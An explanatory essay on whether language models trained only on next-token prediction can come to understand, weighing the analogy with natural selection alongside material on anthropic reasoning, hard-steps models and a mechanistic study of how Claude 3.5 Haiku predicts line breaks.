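# Evolution, Reproductive Fitness and What Next-Token Prediction Can Produce

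## Next-token prediction, reproductive fitness and the objection from a narrow objective

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are first trained only to predict which piece of text comes next. Some critics conclude that such a system cannot understand anything, however good its answers look. A common reply is that natural selection favored organisms only for their reproduction, yet some of them came to understand a good deal. The field "remains deeply divided" on whether language models understand what they read and write, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Judging the reply from evolution requires a fairly exact idea of what training and natural selection each select for, which takes a little arithmetic and biology.

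### Tokens and the prediction loss

Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which are chunks of characters from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each one with a number. Many tokens are whole words, but plenty are meaningless fragments. For example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, *Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026). Tokenizers can split numbers just as oddly. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, received "940" as one token but "941" as two, "9" and "41". In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) attribute much of the trouble that language models have had with long sums to this quirk.

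The model is a function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes a sequence of tokens and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The cat is on the", a decent model gives "mat" a high probability, "roof" a lower one and "of" almost none. To compute these probabilities, the function turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and then revises each vector layer by layer, based on the tokens around it. The vector for "bat" might start with features of both the animal and the sports gear. Keller and Eisenmann explain that if "baseball" occurs earlier in the passage, the layers may remove the animal features. To produce text, a surrounding program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the function again.

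Training compares the probabilities with what the text actually contained. For a text of $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$, the prediction loss (its technical name is cross-entropy) is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log_2 p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The loss in next-token prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that came next, averaged over the text. If the model gave a token a probability of 0.25, the loss for that token is 2 bits, because the base-2 logarithm of 0.25 is −2. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 1 bit, a probability of 1 gives zero, and a probability of one in a thousand gives about 10 bits, so confident mistakes add heavily to the loss. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026), a paper on reasoning in language models, sums the same quantity over the whole training corpus instead of averaging it. It also explains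 that the formula takes this form because multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens gives the probability of the entire text, so a lower loss means a higher probability for the whole corpus. Whether a sentence is true or useful affects the loss only by affecting which tokens appear in the text.

Gradient descent lowers the loss by adjusting the model's weights in small steps. The weights start random, so the first predictions are no better than chance. For each weight $w$, an algorithm calculates how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly, then shifts every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss: $w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\partial L/\partial w$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. It repeats this over many batches of text. Anything the weights encode about grammar or geography got there because it reduced the loss, not because an engineer wrote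 it in.

### Pretraining and post-training

Developers train a modern chatbot in two stages. In pretraining, they run gradient descent on the prediction loss over text and code, often trillions of words. This produces a base model, which Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call "a highly capable but hardly useful completion engine". It continues text plausibly, but a plausible continuation of a question is often not an answer. One workaround is to put a short made-up conversation between a user and a knowledgeable assistant before the real question, so that the most likely continuation is the assistant's next line (Shanahan, 2022, *Talking About Large Language Models*).

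Post-training changes the weights further. Developers continue training on curated examples of good conversation. They also have people rank several responses to the same prompt, train a second network (the reward model) to predict those rankings, and adjust the language model towards responses that score well. For reasoning models, they also reward correct answers to problems a computer can check, such as equations, and train the model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. The leading models of 2025 and 2026 go through both stages. Keller and Eisenmann credit the recent advances to newer fine-tuning methods as well as to bigger models and datasets.

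Accounts differ on whether post-training makes a chatbot something other than a token predictor. Shanahan thought it changed his account very little. On his view, the result is still a model of how tokens are distributed in human language, slightly skewed towards what raters approve of, and adding enough approved text to the corpus could in principle produce the same thing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, hold that the training is for prediction "from start to finish". Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, disagree, arguing that a thing's function can change once its makers start improving it for a new use. They liken post-trained models to Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy when the manufacturer added colours and moulds. WD-40, by contrast, is still a water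 displacer even though plenty of people use it as a lubricant, because nobody seems to have reworked the basic formula for lubrication.

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber seem to be right about what is scored in training. Under a checkable reward, there is no next token in a corpus to match, and correct solutions all earn the same reward however they are worded. Shanahan's equivalence may well hold for outputs. But it would also hold for one person's emails, given enough of them to train on, so it settles little about what a system was trained to do.

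Strictly speaking, the objection from a narrow objective therefore applies only to base models. This limit weakens the critic's case less than one might expect, because base models already do surprising things. When a prompt contains a few English sentences with their French translations and then a new English sentence, a large base model will usually supply the French, though nobody trained it on translation as a separate task.

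### Natural selection and fitness

Natural selection occurs when individuals in a population vary, offspring tend to inherit the variations, and some variants leave more offspring than others. The more prolific variants then become more common over the generations. The peppered moth is the textbook case. In English woods black with soot, birds found pale moths more easily than dark ones. Moths inherit their colour, so dark moths left more descendants, and within some decades they made up most of the population around the industrial cities. When the air cleared, pale moths became more common again, and nobody had set a target for either change.

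Fitness is an organism's expected reproductive success in its environment. A well-camouflaged moth killed by a falling branch is no less fit for its bad luck, because fitness depends on expected rather than actual success. Philosophers of biology still dispute exactly what kind of quantity fitness is. Counting only an individual's own young leaves out the help it gives to relatives. Worker bees, for example, spend their lives raising the queen's offspring and mostly have none themselves. To deal with such cases, the biologist W. D. Hamilton introduced inclusive fitness in 1964, which adds an organism's effects on the reproduction of its relatives, weighted by how closely related they are. Full siblings in most animals have a relatedness of one half. An animal that gives up one offspring so that a sister can raise three extra ones loses 1 and gains 3 × ½ = 1.5, so selection can spread a tendency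 to help in this way.

Fitness plays roughly the same role in evolution as prediction loss does in pretraining, in that both determine which variations last. Neither specifies a mechanism. The definition of fitness doesn't include eyes or memory, just as the formula for the loss doesn't include syntax or arithmetic.

### The objection as an argument

Set out in steps, the critic's reasoning goes like this:

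1. Developers train the language model only to predict tokens.
2. Whatever someone trains only for X does only X.
3. Predicting tokens is not understanding.
4. So the language model does not understand.

Some people hold a view close to this. Keller and Eisenmann quote the ethicist David Leslie, who concludes from the way models work that they "stitch together vectorized symbol strings based on the probabilities of their co-occurrence" and lack the basic capacities for meaning. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber call the "just next token" view popular among AI modellers, and they cite Shanahan for it. Shanahan did reply to the suggestion that a model which solves unfamiliar reasoning problems must be doing more than predicting tokens by saying that "it is an engineering fact that this is what an LLM does". But he is a poor example of the view. In his next sentence he calls it noteworthy that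 prediction is enough to solve such problems, and two years later, in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he rejected the reductionist reading outright. He was concerned with when a word like "belief" is appropriate, and he thought it became more appropriate as engineers gave the model cameras, tools and a body.

The argument depends on what "does" means. If it refers to the model's output, a token predictor does only prediction, but understanding might still be part of how it arrives at that output, so the conclusion does not follow. If "does" covers everything that goes on inside the model, the conclusion follows, but the claim that training for X yields only X becomes a bold generalisation about the insides of trained systems. Millière and Buckner call the move from one sense to the other the redescription fallacy. In their 2024 introduction, they compare it to arguing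 that a piano cannot produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings. The reply from evolution challenges the generalisation that training for X yields only X.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye offer the most careful current version of a related argument. They conclude that a model's outputs have no meaning, because meaning requires intentions and the model has no suitable ones. But one of their steps infers the model's inner states from its training. They write that if language models have any implicit beliefs, these are beliefs about statistical correlations between tokens, since tokens are what the training was about. This applies the same generalisation to belief. They also argue, independently of this step, that "bat" enters the model as the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about. That is true of the input, but much less clearly true a few layers later, once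 context has altered the vector.

A more cautious critic can grant that training on prediction might have produced understanding, but argue that the training already explains the fluent text, so there is no reason to suppose that it did. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) distinguish arguments like this, that a model's history makes a mental capacity superfluous as an explanation, from arguments that its history excludes the capacity. The four-step argument is of the second kind. They answer the cautious critic that explanations by training and by understanding need not compete. "Next-token prediction on broad data" is a general label for many tasks, including continuing "2 + 2 =". A model could have learned to continue that string correctly by learning to add, or it could have memorised the string. An example from biology can show that a simple objective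 does not exclude understanding, but finding out which of these happened in a given model requires examining its internals.

The "stochastic parrot" charge, which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues made famous in 2021, is that a model produces strings people can interpret but has no knowledge of what they mean. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber distinguish this from the objection from a narrow objective because neither obviously implies the other. A mechanism for predicting words could in principle be sensitive to meaning, and real parrots mimic sounds without predicting anything. Bender and her colleagues based their charge on the training data, which never included sharing thoughts with a listener, whereas the objection from a narrow objective is based on what the training scores. If engineers trained a model on years of live conversation and camera footage, still with nothing but prediction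 loss, the parrot charge would be much weaker but the objection from a narrow objective would be unaffected. Likewise, even if evolution shows that a simple objective doesn't prevent understanding, it doesn't follow that text is enough to learn from.

### What "understanding" will mean

Understanding has no agreed definition. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues treat it as a relation between a system and a target, so the question of whether a model understands is incomplete until someone specifies the target. According to Keller and Eisenmann, their framework also separates accounts based on ability from accounts based on internal models, and a machine can satisfy the first kind but not the second.

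The working sense here draws on both. A system understands some part of the world to the extent that it has representations of that part and uses them flexibly. A representation is an internal state that carries information about something and that the system uses in producing its behaviour. Carrying information isn't enough, because a network can contain information that has no effect on what it does. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) defends a similar view, that understanding requires an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities and supports reliable prediction. Freeborn thinks that deep learning systems often meet this standard, though they usually fall short of the scientific ideal.

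This argument does not extend to consciousness. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues argue that knowledge and belief are undemanding enough that ordinary evidence can justify attributing them to a model, but that attributing felt experience calls for much more caution. Human writing is full of descriptions of experience, so a model trained to predict that writing would produce such descriptions whether or not it felt anything.

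"Flexibly" is the hard part to define, but a test by the psychologist Tomer Ullman gives some idea of what it means. In a classic puzzle, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so believes it holds chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent. GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, often solved the original puzzle but failed to recognise that a person looking at a transparent bag would know it held popcorn. This suggests that the model may have memorised the puzzle. But Keller and Eisenmann also report that Pi and colleagues (2025) later found that many such errors went away when the prompt spelled out what transparency implies. Where that fix works, the model could apparently keep track of what the person believed, and its mistake was about what someone can see through a transparent bag.

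## The argument from evolution, premise by premise

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the reply from evolution its best-known form in his talk *Could a Large Language Model Be Conscious?* at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in November 2022. On a slide for the talk, he granted that developers train language models to minimize prediction error, but he compared this with evolution, where maximizing fitness "can lead to novel processes post-evolution". In the published version (2023), he wrote that a critic could also complain that all living things do is maximize fitness. But the best way for organisms to maximize fitness turned out to involve remarkable capacities such as seeing, flying and "even having world-models". A world model is a structured set of representations of how some part of the world is and how it changes, like a rat's knowledge of the routes through its burrow.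 The best way to minimize prediction error may likewise turn out to involve world models.

Chalmers brought up world models because many theories of consciousness require them. His reasoning about them doesn't depend on his claims about consciousness. He put the chance that the language models of the time were conscious at under 10 percent.

In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) joke that by the critic's standards, humans are "just next-child producers". They want to expose the mistake of assuming that a simple objective must produce a simple system. They call dismissing a model as "just" a predictor "Justaism", a term from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, and complain that people who do this often fail to name the capacity the model supposedly lacks.

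A longer treatment comes from the blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander (2026), in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, thinks the critics confuse levels of optimization. Evolution shaped the human genome for survival and reproduction, but a genome can't hold the vocabulary of a language or the face of a particular mother, so it builds a brain that learns. According to a theory called predictive coding, the brain learns largely by predicting what the senses will deliver next and adjusting its connections when it gets this wrong. So people are also predictors on one level, and reproducers on the level above, yet neither fact shows up in how a person adds 27 and 15. Nobody does it by thinking about children, or about their next sensation. They carry the one. Predictive coding is still disputed as a general theory of the brain, but the comparison with reproduction works without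 it. (Alexander admits that this comparison is slightly off, because it matches evolution's outer level with the inner level of AI training.)

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, the philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) respond to the charge that language models are "stochastic parrots". They take it to mean that models don't represent the world because nobody trained them to, which is much like the objection from a narrow objective. They reply that the charge would also count against humans, whose thinking involves a great deal of pattern recognition and statistical learning. They add that representing the world could be a means of predicting text, and that large models have gained abilities outside their training objective, such as learning a new task from a few examples in the prompt. They don't mention evolution in this reply, but elsewhere in the paper they compare it directly to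 training, saying that traits that raise fitness tend to persist, as do configurations of weights that reduce prediction error.

These passages support claims of very different strength. Hussain and colleagues say they make no positive case for cognition in language models, whereas Chalmers concludes that good enough training "ought to" produce world models.

### The counterexample claim

The most modest use of evolution is as a counterexample. It shows that a simple objective need not produce a simple system:

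1. Natural selection favoured variants only for their effect on reproduction.
2. Natural selection produced humans.
3. Humans understand parts of the world, and understanding is not the same thing as reproducing.
4. So a process with one simple objective can produce a system that does more than the objective mentions.

The critic relied on the generalisation that anything trained only for X does only X. A single exception refutes a generalisation, so the argument would work just as well if humans were the only species that had ever understood anything.

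If understanding counts as part of how humans reproduce, so that humans still do "only" reproduction, then it could equally count as part of how a model predicts tokens. A critic who defends the generalisation this way can no longer say that predicting tokens excludes understanding. The defence also fits poorly with Alexander's example of a monk who takes a vow of celibacy, a decision he makes with a brain that evolution shaped for reproduction.

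A more promising reply for the critic is that natural selection isn't training. Nobody set it a target, so humans are not an exception to a rule about things people train. That is fair, but it leaves the critic with a rule that covers only engineered systems, and the critic still needs a reason to believe it. Hussain and colleagues argue that, for consistency, anyone who reduces a model to its training objective has to show why the same reduction doesn't apply to humans. The critic may have a good answer, perhaps that prediction loss differs from fitness in some way that matters for understanding. But the critic's case would then depend on that difference rather than on the simplicity of the objective.

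The more cautious critic, who says only that training makes understanding unnecessary as an explanation, doesn't need the generalisation. According to Grzankowski and colleagues, that argument succeeds only if the explanation from training competes with the explanation from understanding and is the better of the two.

Biologists can often explain the same behavior in two compatible ways. A hawk catches voles because it can see them, and also because its ancestors caught more prey than their rivals and had more offspring. These explanations are compatible because the history of selection explains why the hawk can see at all.

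Grzankowski and colleagues point out that "it was trained to predict the next token" fits any output, so it gives no basis for forecasting how the model will do on a new problem. The claim that a model can work out what other people believe is a better explanation in this respect, because it implies that the model should pass new tests of that ability.

### The possibility claim

It doesn't follow that prediction training could produce understanding. Suppose a grower breeds tomatoes for redness and nothing else, and keeps it up for ten million years. The objective is at least as simple as reproduction, but it would be astonishing if the tomatoes came to understand anything. Understanding wouldn't make a tomato redder, and tomatoes have no nervous system for the breeding to improve. Someone who wants to argue from evolution to language models has to show that prediction training is more like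 natural selection than like tomato breeding. The argument then looks something like this:

1. Selection for fitness produced understanding because understanding helped some organisms to reproduce, and because small inherited variations could add up to it.
2. Understanding what a text is about would similarly lower a model's prediction loss, and small changes to the weights could add up to it.
3. Prediction training lacks nothing else that selection needed in order to produce understanding.
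4. So prediction training could produce understanding.

It is quite plausible that understanding would lower the loss. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of a physics textbook, whose words are easier to predict for a system with some grasp of the physics. Hussain and colleagues add that people wrote most of the training text with purposes in mind, so a model that captured those purposes should predict better. A tenant who wants a deposit back and a tenant who wants to stay on good terms with the landlord may open their letters identically but will probably end them differently.

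It is harder to say whether training can get there by small changes. Chalmers finds it plausible that transformers, the networks behind today's language models, are capable in principle of deep and robust world models. But a network could be able to represent a structure that gradient descent never finds. The claim that prediction training "could" produce understanding is presumably about networks and texts that people might really use. It would be much less interesting if it were only that some setting of the weights would produce understanding.

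The third premise, that nothing else is missing, is the most open to attack because nobody has a full list of what selection required. Hussain and colleagues concede that the ancestral environment may have been richer than online text, though they think training on text might reach cognition in another way. People who believe that understanding requires a body will also reject the premise, and evolution offers no counterexample, because every organism that understands anything has a body.

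### The likelihood claim

Chalmers draws a stronger conclusion in the paragraph after his comparison with evolution. He thinks that "good enough optimization" of prediction error, if it searches a wide enough range of possible models, should produce robust world models. He generalises from the example of predicting discussions of the New York subway, where he says a robust model of the subway system would help a lot. Suppose a text describes someone boarding a downtown A train at 125th Street during the day, then names the next stop. A predictor that has the route can supply 59th Street, and can do the same for any other station on the line, while a predictor that has only memorised sentences will fail on pairs of stations it has never seen together.

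*Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a more dramatic example. A student interviews a physics professor, who thinks in silence and then answers, and the transcript ends up on the internet. The supplement argues that an AI able to predict the professor's answer to a new question, the first time it appears, must be able to reason about physics at least as well as the professor. This seems right, or nearly right, but it doesn't show that training will produce such an AI. A model can greatly lower its average loss by predicting the grammar, the physics jargon and the professor's habit of starting with "Well, that depends", because the words that carry the new idea are a small share of the total.

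Neither example mentions evolution. Someone who wanted to get the likelihood claim out of evolution would have to argue differently:

1. Selection for fitness, if it goes on long enough, usually produces understanding.
2. Prediction training resembles selection for fitness in the relevant respects.
3. So good enough prediction training will probably produce understanding.

The word "usually" is the problem. Natural selection has worked on every lineage alive today for as long as it has worked on ours, and only ours has anything like human understanding. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, cite estimates of 4 to 6 × 10³⁰ prokaryotes (bacteria and other single cells without a nucleus), 10¹⁹ insects and fewer than 10¹⁰ humans. If how often selection for fitness has produced such understanding is any guide, the likelihood claim looks hopeless.

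Success should be rare for several reasons. Shulman and Bostrom note that intelligence often has drawbacks, such as higher energy use and slower maturation, which can outweigh the benefits of smarter behaviour. In a very dangerous environment, an animal may not live long enough to benefit from what it learns. Much of selection also acts on traits unrelated to intelligence, as when immune systems and parasites keep evolving in response to each other.

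The objection is weaker if the standard is lower than human understanding. Many animals plausibly have representations of food, places and rivals and use them flexibly, which is enough for understanding in the working sense. Chalmers also mentioned world models of this sort in his comparison. Counting bacteria may also be unfair, since a world model is much more useful to a system that must predict text about every subject than to a bacterium in a hot spring. But this last point is an argument from what the task rewards rather than from how often selection succeeds.

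### Why observers always see a success

Human intelligence, the one success that everybody cites, is also poor evidence of how often selection succeeds. Shulman and Bostrom developed this point in response to an older argument that human-level AI is feasible. Hans Moravec and Chalmers himself had argued that blind evolution produced human intelligence, so clever engineers can probably do it too. Shulman and Bostrom identified a hidden premise in this argument, that if evolution produced human intelligence, it was not extremely hard for evolution to do so.

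They compare two scenarios. In Non-hard Intelligence, brains can improve smoothly from primitive nervous systems to the human level, and most planets with life end up with intelligent beings. In Hard Intelligence, evolving intelligent beings takes so much luck that it happens on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. In both scenarios, everyone who can ask which one they are in lives on a planet where intelligence evolved. So people can't learn the answer just by noticing that they evolved, at least on the most natural view.

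Philosophers disagree about whether that natural way is correct. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the dispute with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and if it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You wake up and find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. According to the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were picked at random from the observers who actually exist. You were certain to be in one of the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but had only a 1 in 100 chance if it landed tails, so the probability of heads is now 100/101.

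Under the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence is also evidence for hypotheses with more observers. Before you see your room number, tails is 100 times as likely as heads, because tails means 100 times as many people. Finding yourself in one of the first ten rooms exactly cancels this advantage, so heads and tails become equally likely.

The two assumptions give very different results when applied to evolution. Under self-sampling among evolved intelligent beings, our existence doesn't change the odds between the scenarios, provided the universe is big enough to contain somebody either way. The Self-Indication Assumption multiplies the odds in favour of Non-hard Intelligence by 10¹⁰⁰⁰, because that scenario has so many more planets with observers like us. Even if all the other evidence favoured Hard Intelligence by 10²⁴ to one, the odds against it would still be 10⁹⁷⁶ to one. That would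 remove the worry about luck, but few people will want to settle a question in biology this way. By the same reasoning, anyone who gives any positive probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that it is real.

### Octopuses, crows and hard steps

Anyone who sticks with self-sampling needs evidence that the selection effect doesn't distort the inference. Other clever animals provide some, because our existence guarantees only that intelligence evolved in our own ancestors, not that anything similar happened elsewhere on the tree of life.

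According to Shulman and Bostrom, the last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses nevertheless have large central nervous systems, good memories and some use of tools. The line that led to crows split from ours about 300 million years ago, yet a crow named Betty, with no training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line split from ours about 100 million years ago, also use tools and have some sense of number. If getting from a worm's nervous system to memory and tool use took incredible luck, it would be very strange for it to have happened several times on the same planet.

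These animals still share many traits with us, and any of those traits could have evolved through a lucky accident. Shulman and Bostrom say that nervous systems, for example, evolved only once. A shared inheritance can also be easy to miss. Eyes developed in many separate lineages, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had. Crow or octopus intelligence also might not scale up, much as a program that plays brilliant chess can't easily be adapted to do anything else. And no other lineage has reached human-level intelligence, so the final steps could be the hard ones. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evidence is consistent with intelligence being exceedingly hard to evolve. But they think the evidence rules out many of the particular ways it could have been hard, so the argument from evolution should still raise confidence in human-level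 AI somewhat.

A separate line of research asks the same question about the whole history of life. The physicist Brandon Carter proposed that evolution had to get through a few "hard steps" on the way to intelligent observers. Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, defines a hard step as one that is "against the odds within the allowed time". Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, explains how the dates of past events can be used to estimate the number of steps. Suppose a planet stays habitable for a time $t_h$ and evolution needs $n$ hard steps in sequence. On the rare planets where all of them happen in time, the average date of step number $m$ is

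$$\langle t_m\rangle = \frac{m\,t_h}{n+1}$$

The steps therefore tend to be evenly spaced, with the last one near the end of the habitable period. Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed. If the Earth is habitable for 6 billion years in all, three steps fit exactly, since 3 × 6 / 4 = 4.5. Carter originally assumed 10 billion years, which suggested a single step.

This spacing barely depends on how unlikely each step is, which matters for the frequency objection. As long as every step is improbable enough, the formula gives the same dates even if the odds are much longer. So even if the model is right, we can conclude from it only that intelligence is rare, not how rare.

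The hard-steps model may be wrong. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that there were no hard steps. Some innovations seem to have happened only once, but they argue that mechanisms other than improbability can explain this. They attribute our late arrival to the state of the planet. If the early Earth was unfit for humans and for some of the intermediate forms that led to them, humans could not evolve until a succession of what they call "environmental windows" had opened.

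Defenders of hard steps have partly accepted this. Watson agrees that changes in the planet caused long delays, and when he includes them in the model, the estimate falls from between three and six hard steps to two or three. The economist Robin Hanson, replying to the paper in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, still finds that a sequence of roughly three to nine hard steps explains most of the record reasonably well, though he too says fewer would be enough if delays took up some of the time.

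How much this matters for language models depends on where the hard steps were. Watson's leading candidates are the origin of oxygen-releasing photosynthesis and the origin of complex cells with a nucleus. He also considers the peculiar way animal bodies are put together. None of these is a step from a simple nervous system to understanding, and an artificial neural network doesn't have to repeat any of them. Intelligent life could therefore be extremely rare in the universe for reasons unrelated to how hard it is for brains to produce minds. That somewhat weakens the frequency objection, but it doesn't save the premise that selection usually produces understanding, because most animals with nervous systems haven't become as clever as crows despite hundreds of millions of years of evolution.

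### The subway argument on its own

Chalmers would probably answer that he never needed the premise. His argument about the subway goes roughly as follows:

1. In the long run, systems with world models of what texts describe will predict the texts better than systems without them.
2. Networks of the kind that developers train can contain such world models.
3. Good enough optimization, over a broad enough range of networks, will find the ones that predict best.
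4. So good enough prediction training ought to produce world models.

The argument depends on what lowers the loss and how well training finds it, not on how often natural selection produced intelligent life. Even if such life arose on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, knowing the route of the A train would still help a model predict sentences about it. Whether the best possible predictor must contain a world model is as much a mathematical question as a biological one.

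This answer seems to work against the frequency objection as stated, but the biological record still gives reason for caution about the third premise, because a trait that would help an animal may not evolve. Many similar arguments about animals fail. A gazelle that understood how lions plan an ambush would presumably live longer and leave more young, but as far as anyone knows, gazelles have not evolved this understanding despite living with lions for a very long time. The brain tissue required might reduce fitness more than the understanding would increase it, or a partial understanding might be no better than none. Shulman and Bostrom make the general point that evolution can get stuck at a local optimum, a design that no small change improves even though a much better one exists.

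Chalmers's phrase "good enough" excludes such cases, since a process that gets stuck was evidently not good enough. But the more the phrase excludes, the less the conclusion implies about any particular training run, in which developers train a network of limited size on a limited amount of text and then stop. Chalmers himself described the world models of 2023's systems as often fragile, noted that the systems made things up and contradicted themselves, and treated the presence of world models in any existing system as an empirical question. His main evidence was a small network that researchers had trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, and that appeared to keep track of the board.

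## What an optimization process aims at and what its products do

The counterexample claim depends on distinguishing why an organism has a trait from how the trait works. Biologists usually draw this distinction in terms from the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr. In *Cause and Effect in Biology*, Mayr (1961) asked why a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire had started flying south on the night of 25 August.

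### Why the warbler flew south

Mayr listed four causes to explain why a warbler left New Hampshire on a particular day, and he thought them equally legitimate. Warblers eat insects, so it would have starved there in winter. It had inherited a constitution that made it respond to certain signals, unlike the screech owl nesting next to it, which stayed. The days had become short enough to make the warbler ready to migrate. Finally, a mass of cold air passed over that day, and the warbler left.

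The shortening days and the cold air are proximate causes, which act on the individual bird. The lack of winter food and the bird's inherited constitution are ultimate causes, and selection built a response to them into the species over thousands of generations. Mayr held that a complete explanation needs both. According to *Cause and effect in biology revisited*, his view was that the two kinds of cause address different questions and are not alternatives. The paper finds that this view is still widely accepted fifty years later and has had bad effects on biology as well as good ones.

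Mayr thought that biologists had argued needlessly because they confused how a trait develops with why it evolved. He quotes the physiologist Jacques Loeb, who noted that earlier writers explained the growth of a tadpole's legs as an adaptation to life on land. Then an experimenter fed thyroid gland to tadpoles too young to live on land, and they grew legs anyway. Both explanations can be true, although Loeb presented the second as a correction of the first. Thyroid hormone makes the legs grow, and frogs have a system that works this way because legs helped their ancestors on land.

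"It was trained to predict the next token" is an ultimate explanation. It explains why a model's weights have the values they have, but not what calculation those weights carry out. In the same way, "warblers that stayed behind starved" doesn't show whether the birds respond to day length, temperature or the position of the stars, so researchers have to study the birds to find out.

### Taste buds and the monk

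In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, the evolutionary psychologists Tooby and Cosmides (1992) wrote that individual organisms "are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". An adaptation is a trait that spread because it helped ancestors to reproduce, and an organism goes on using it whether or not it still helps. Their reason, quoted in LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, is that selection can't adjust an individual's behaviour to suit the particular situation it is in.

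Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* explains this with taste buds. Fifty thousand years ago, sugar and fat were scarce and valuable, so people who liked them did better. Now they are cheap and often harmful, but our taste buds haven't changed. Yudkowsky observes that nobody deliberately trying to spread their genes would eat a cookie unless they were starving. If taste tracked fitness, people with too many calories and too few vitamins would start to find lettuce delicious.

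Alexander's celibate monk is a more extreme case. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, he describes the monk as using his brain "very far out of distribution", meaning in conditions very unlike those that shaped it. His brain still lets him understand what he is giving up, compare it with what he hopes to gain and plan the next forty years accordingly.

Maximizing fitness and executing adaptations are to some extent compatible descriptions, since the first can explain why organisms behave as they do and the second how. Some products also contain their makers' objective more or less explicitly. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, assigned scores to the positions it could reach and picked moves that led to good ones. So one has to check case by case whether a product calculates the quantity that shaped it. Taste buds plainly don't, and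 neither does a language model, at least not literally. The formula for the prediction loss is part of the training software, and a running model couldn't calculate its own loss because the formula requires the token that actually came next.

### How a Claude model decides where to break a line

A lot of training text, including old emails, source code and court rulings, has lines of limited width. The line break is a token, so a model has to predict it like any other. Alexander chose this example because it is "literally" a next-token prediction task. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) worked out much of how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, predicts these line breaks. Anthropic had post-trained the model, but the task comes straight from pretraining, and even tiny models can do it.

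In one of their prompts, no line is longer than 50 characters, and the unfinished last line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. The next word, "aluminum", would add nine with its space, making 51, so the right prediction is a line break. If the atomic number were 50 instead of 13, the word would be "tin", the line would come to 46 characters, and no break would be needed. A person typing this could see the edge of the page, but the model receives only token numbers, which don't include the tokens' lengths.

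The model first counts the characters in the current line. The vector for each token already contains information about the token's length. Attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens into the vector of the current one, combine these lengths into a running total. A single head gives only a crude count. In effect, it estimates the number of tokens since the last line break, multiplies by an average of about four characters and adjusts for unusually long or short tokens. The heads cover different ranges, and their sum is much more accurate than any one of them. The five main heads in the first layer predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, where 1 would be perfect, and eleven heads across the first two layers reach 0.97.

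The model stores this count as a position on a curve. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's vectors for each count from 1 to 150, the averages lay close to a curve that twists through six dimensions. Giving each count its own dimension would take 150 dimensions. A straight line would take only one, but the model would then have to use very large vectors for the high counts or put neighbouring counts too close together to tell apart. The curve keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable with only a few dimensions and without very large vectors.

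At each line break, the model also stores the length of the line that just ended, on a similar curve. It then has to compare the two numbers. An attention head scores a pair of vectors by multiplying each by a learned matrix and taking the dot product, which is large when the results are long and point the same way. For a current count $i$ and a line width $k$, with vectors $c_i$ and $\ell_k$, the score is

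$$s(i,k) = (W_Q\,c_i)\cdot(W_K\,\ell_k)$$

Before the multiplication, even matching counts and widths point in only loosely similar directions. In certain heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, the matrices twist one curve against the other so that count $i$ lines up almost perfectly with a width slightly greater than $i$. A high score therefore means the line is nearly full, whether the limit is 50 characters or 120. A single boundary head's output is about the same with 5 characters remaining as with 17, so the model uses several heads with different offsets. Together they give a good estimate of the space left, which is 8 characters in the example.

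Meanwhile, other parts of the network have predicted that the next word is "aluminum". Near the end of the network, the vectors for the space remaining and the length of the next word are almost at right angles. The sum of the two vectors is a point, and a flat boundary separates the points where the word fits from the points where it doesn't. With eight characters of space and a nine-character word, the point falls on the side where the word doesn't fit, so the model gives the line break a probability of 0.79.

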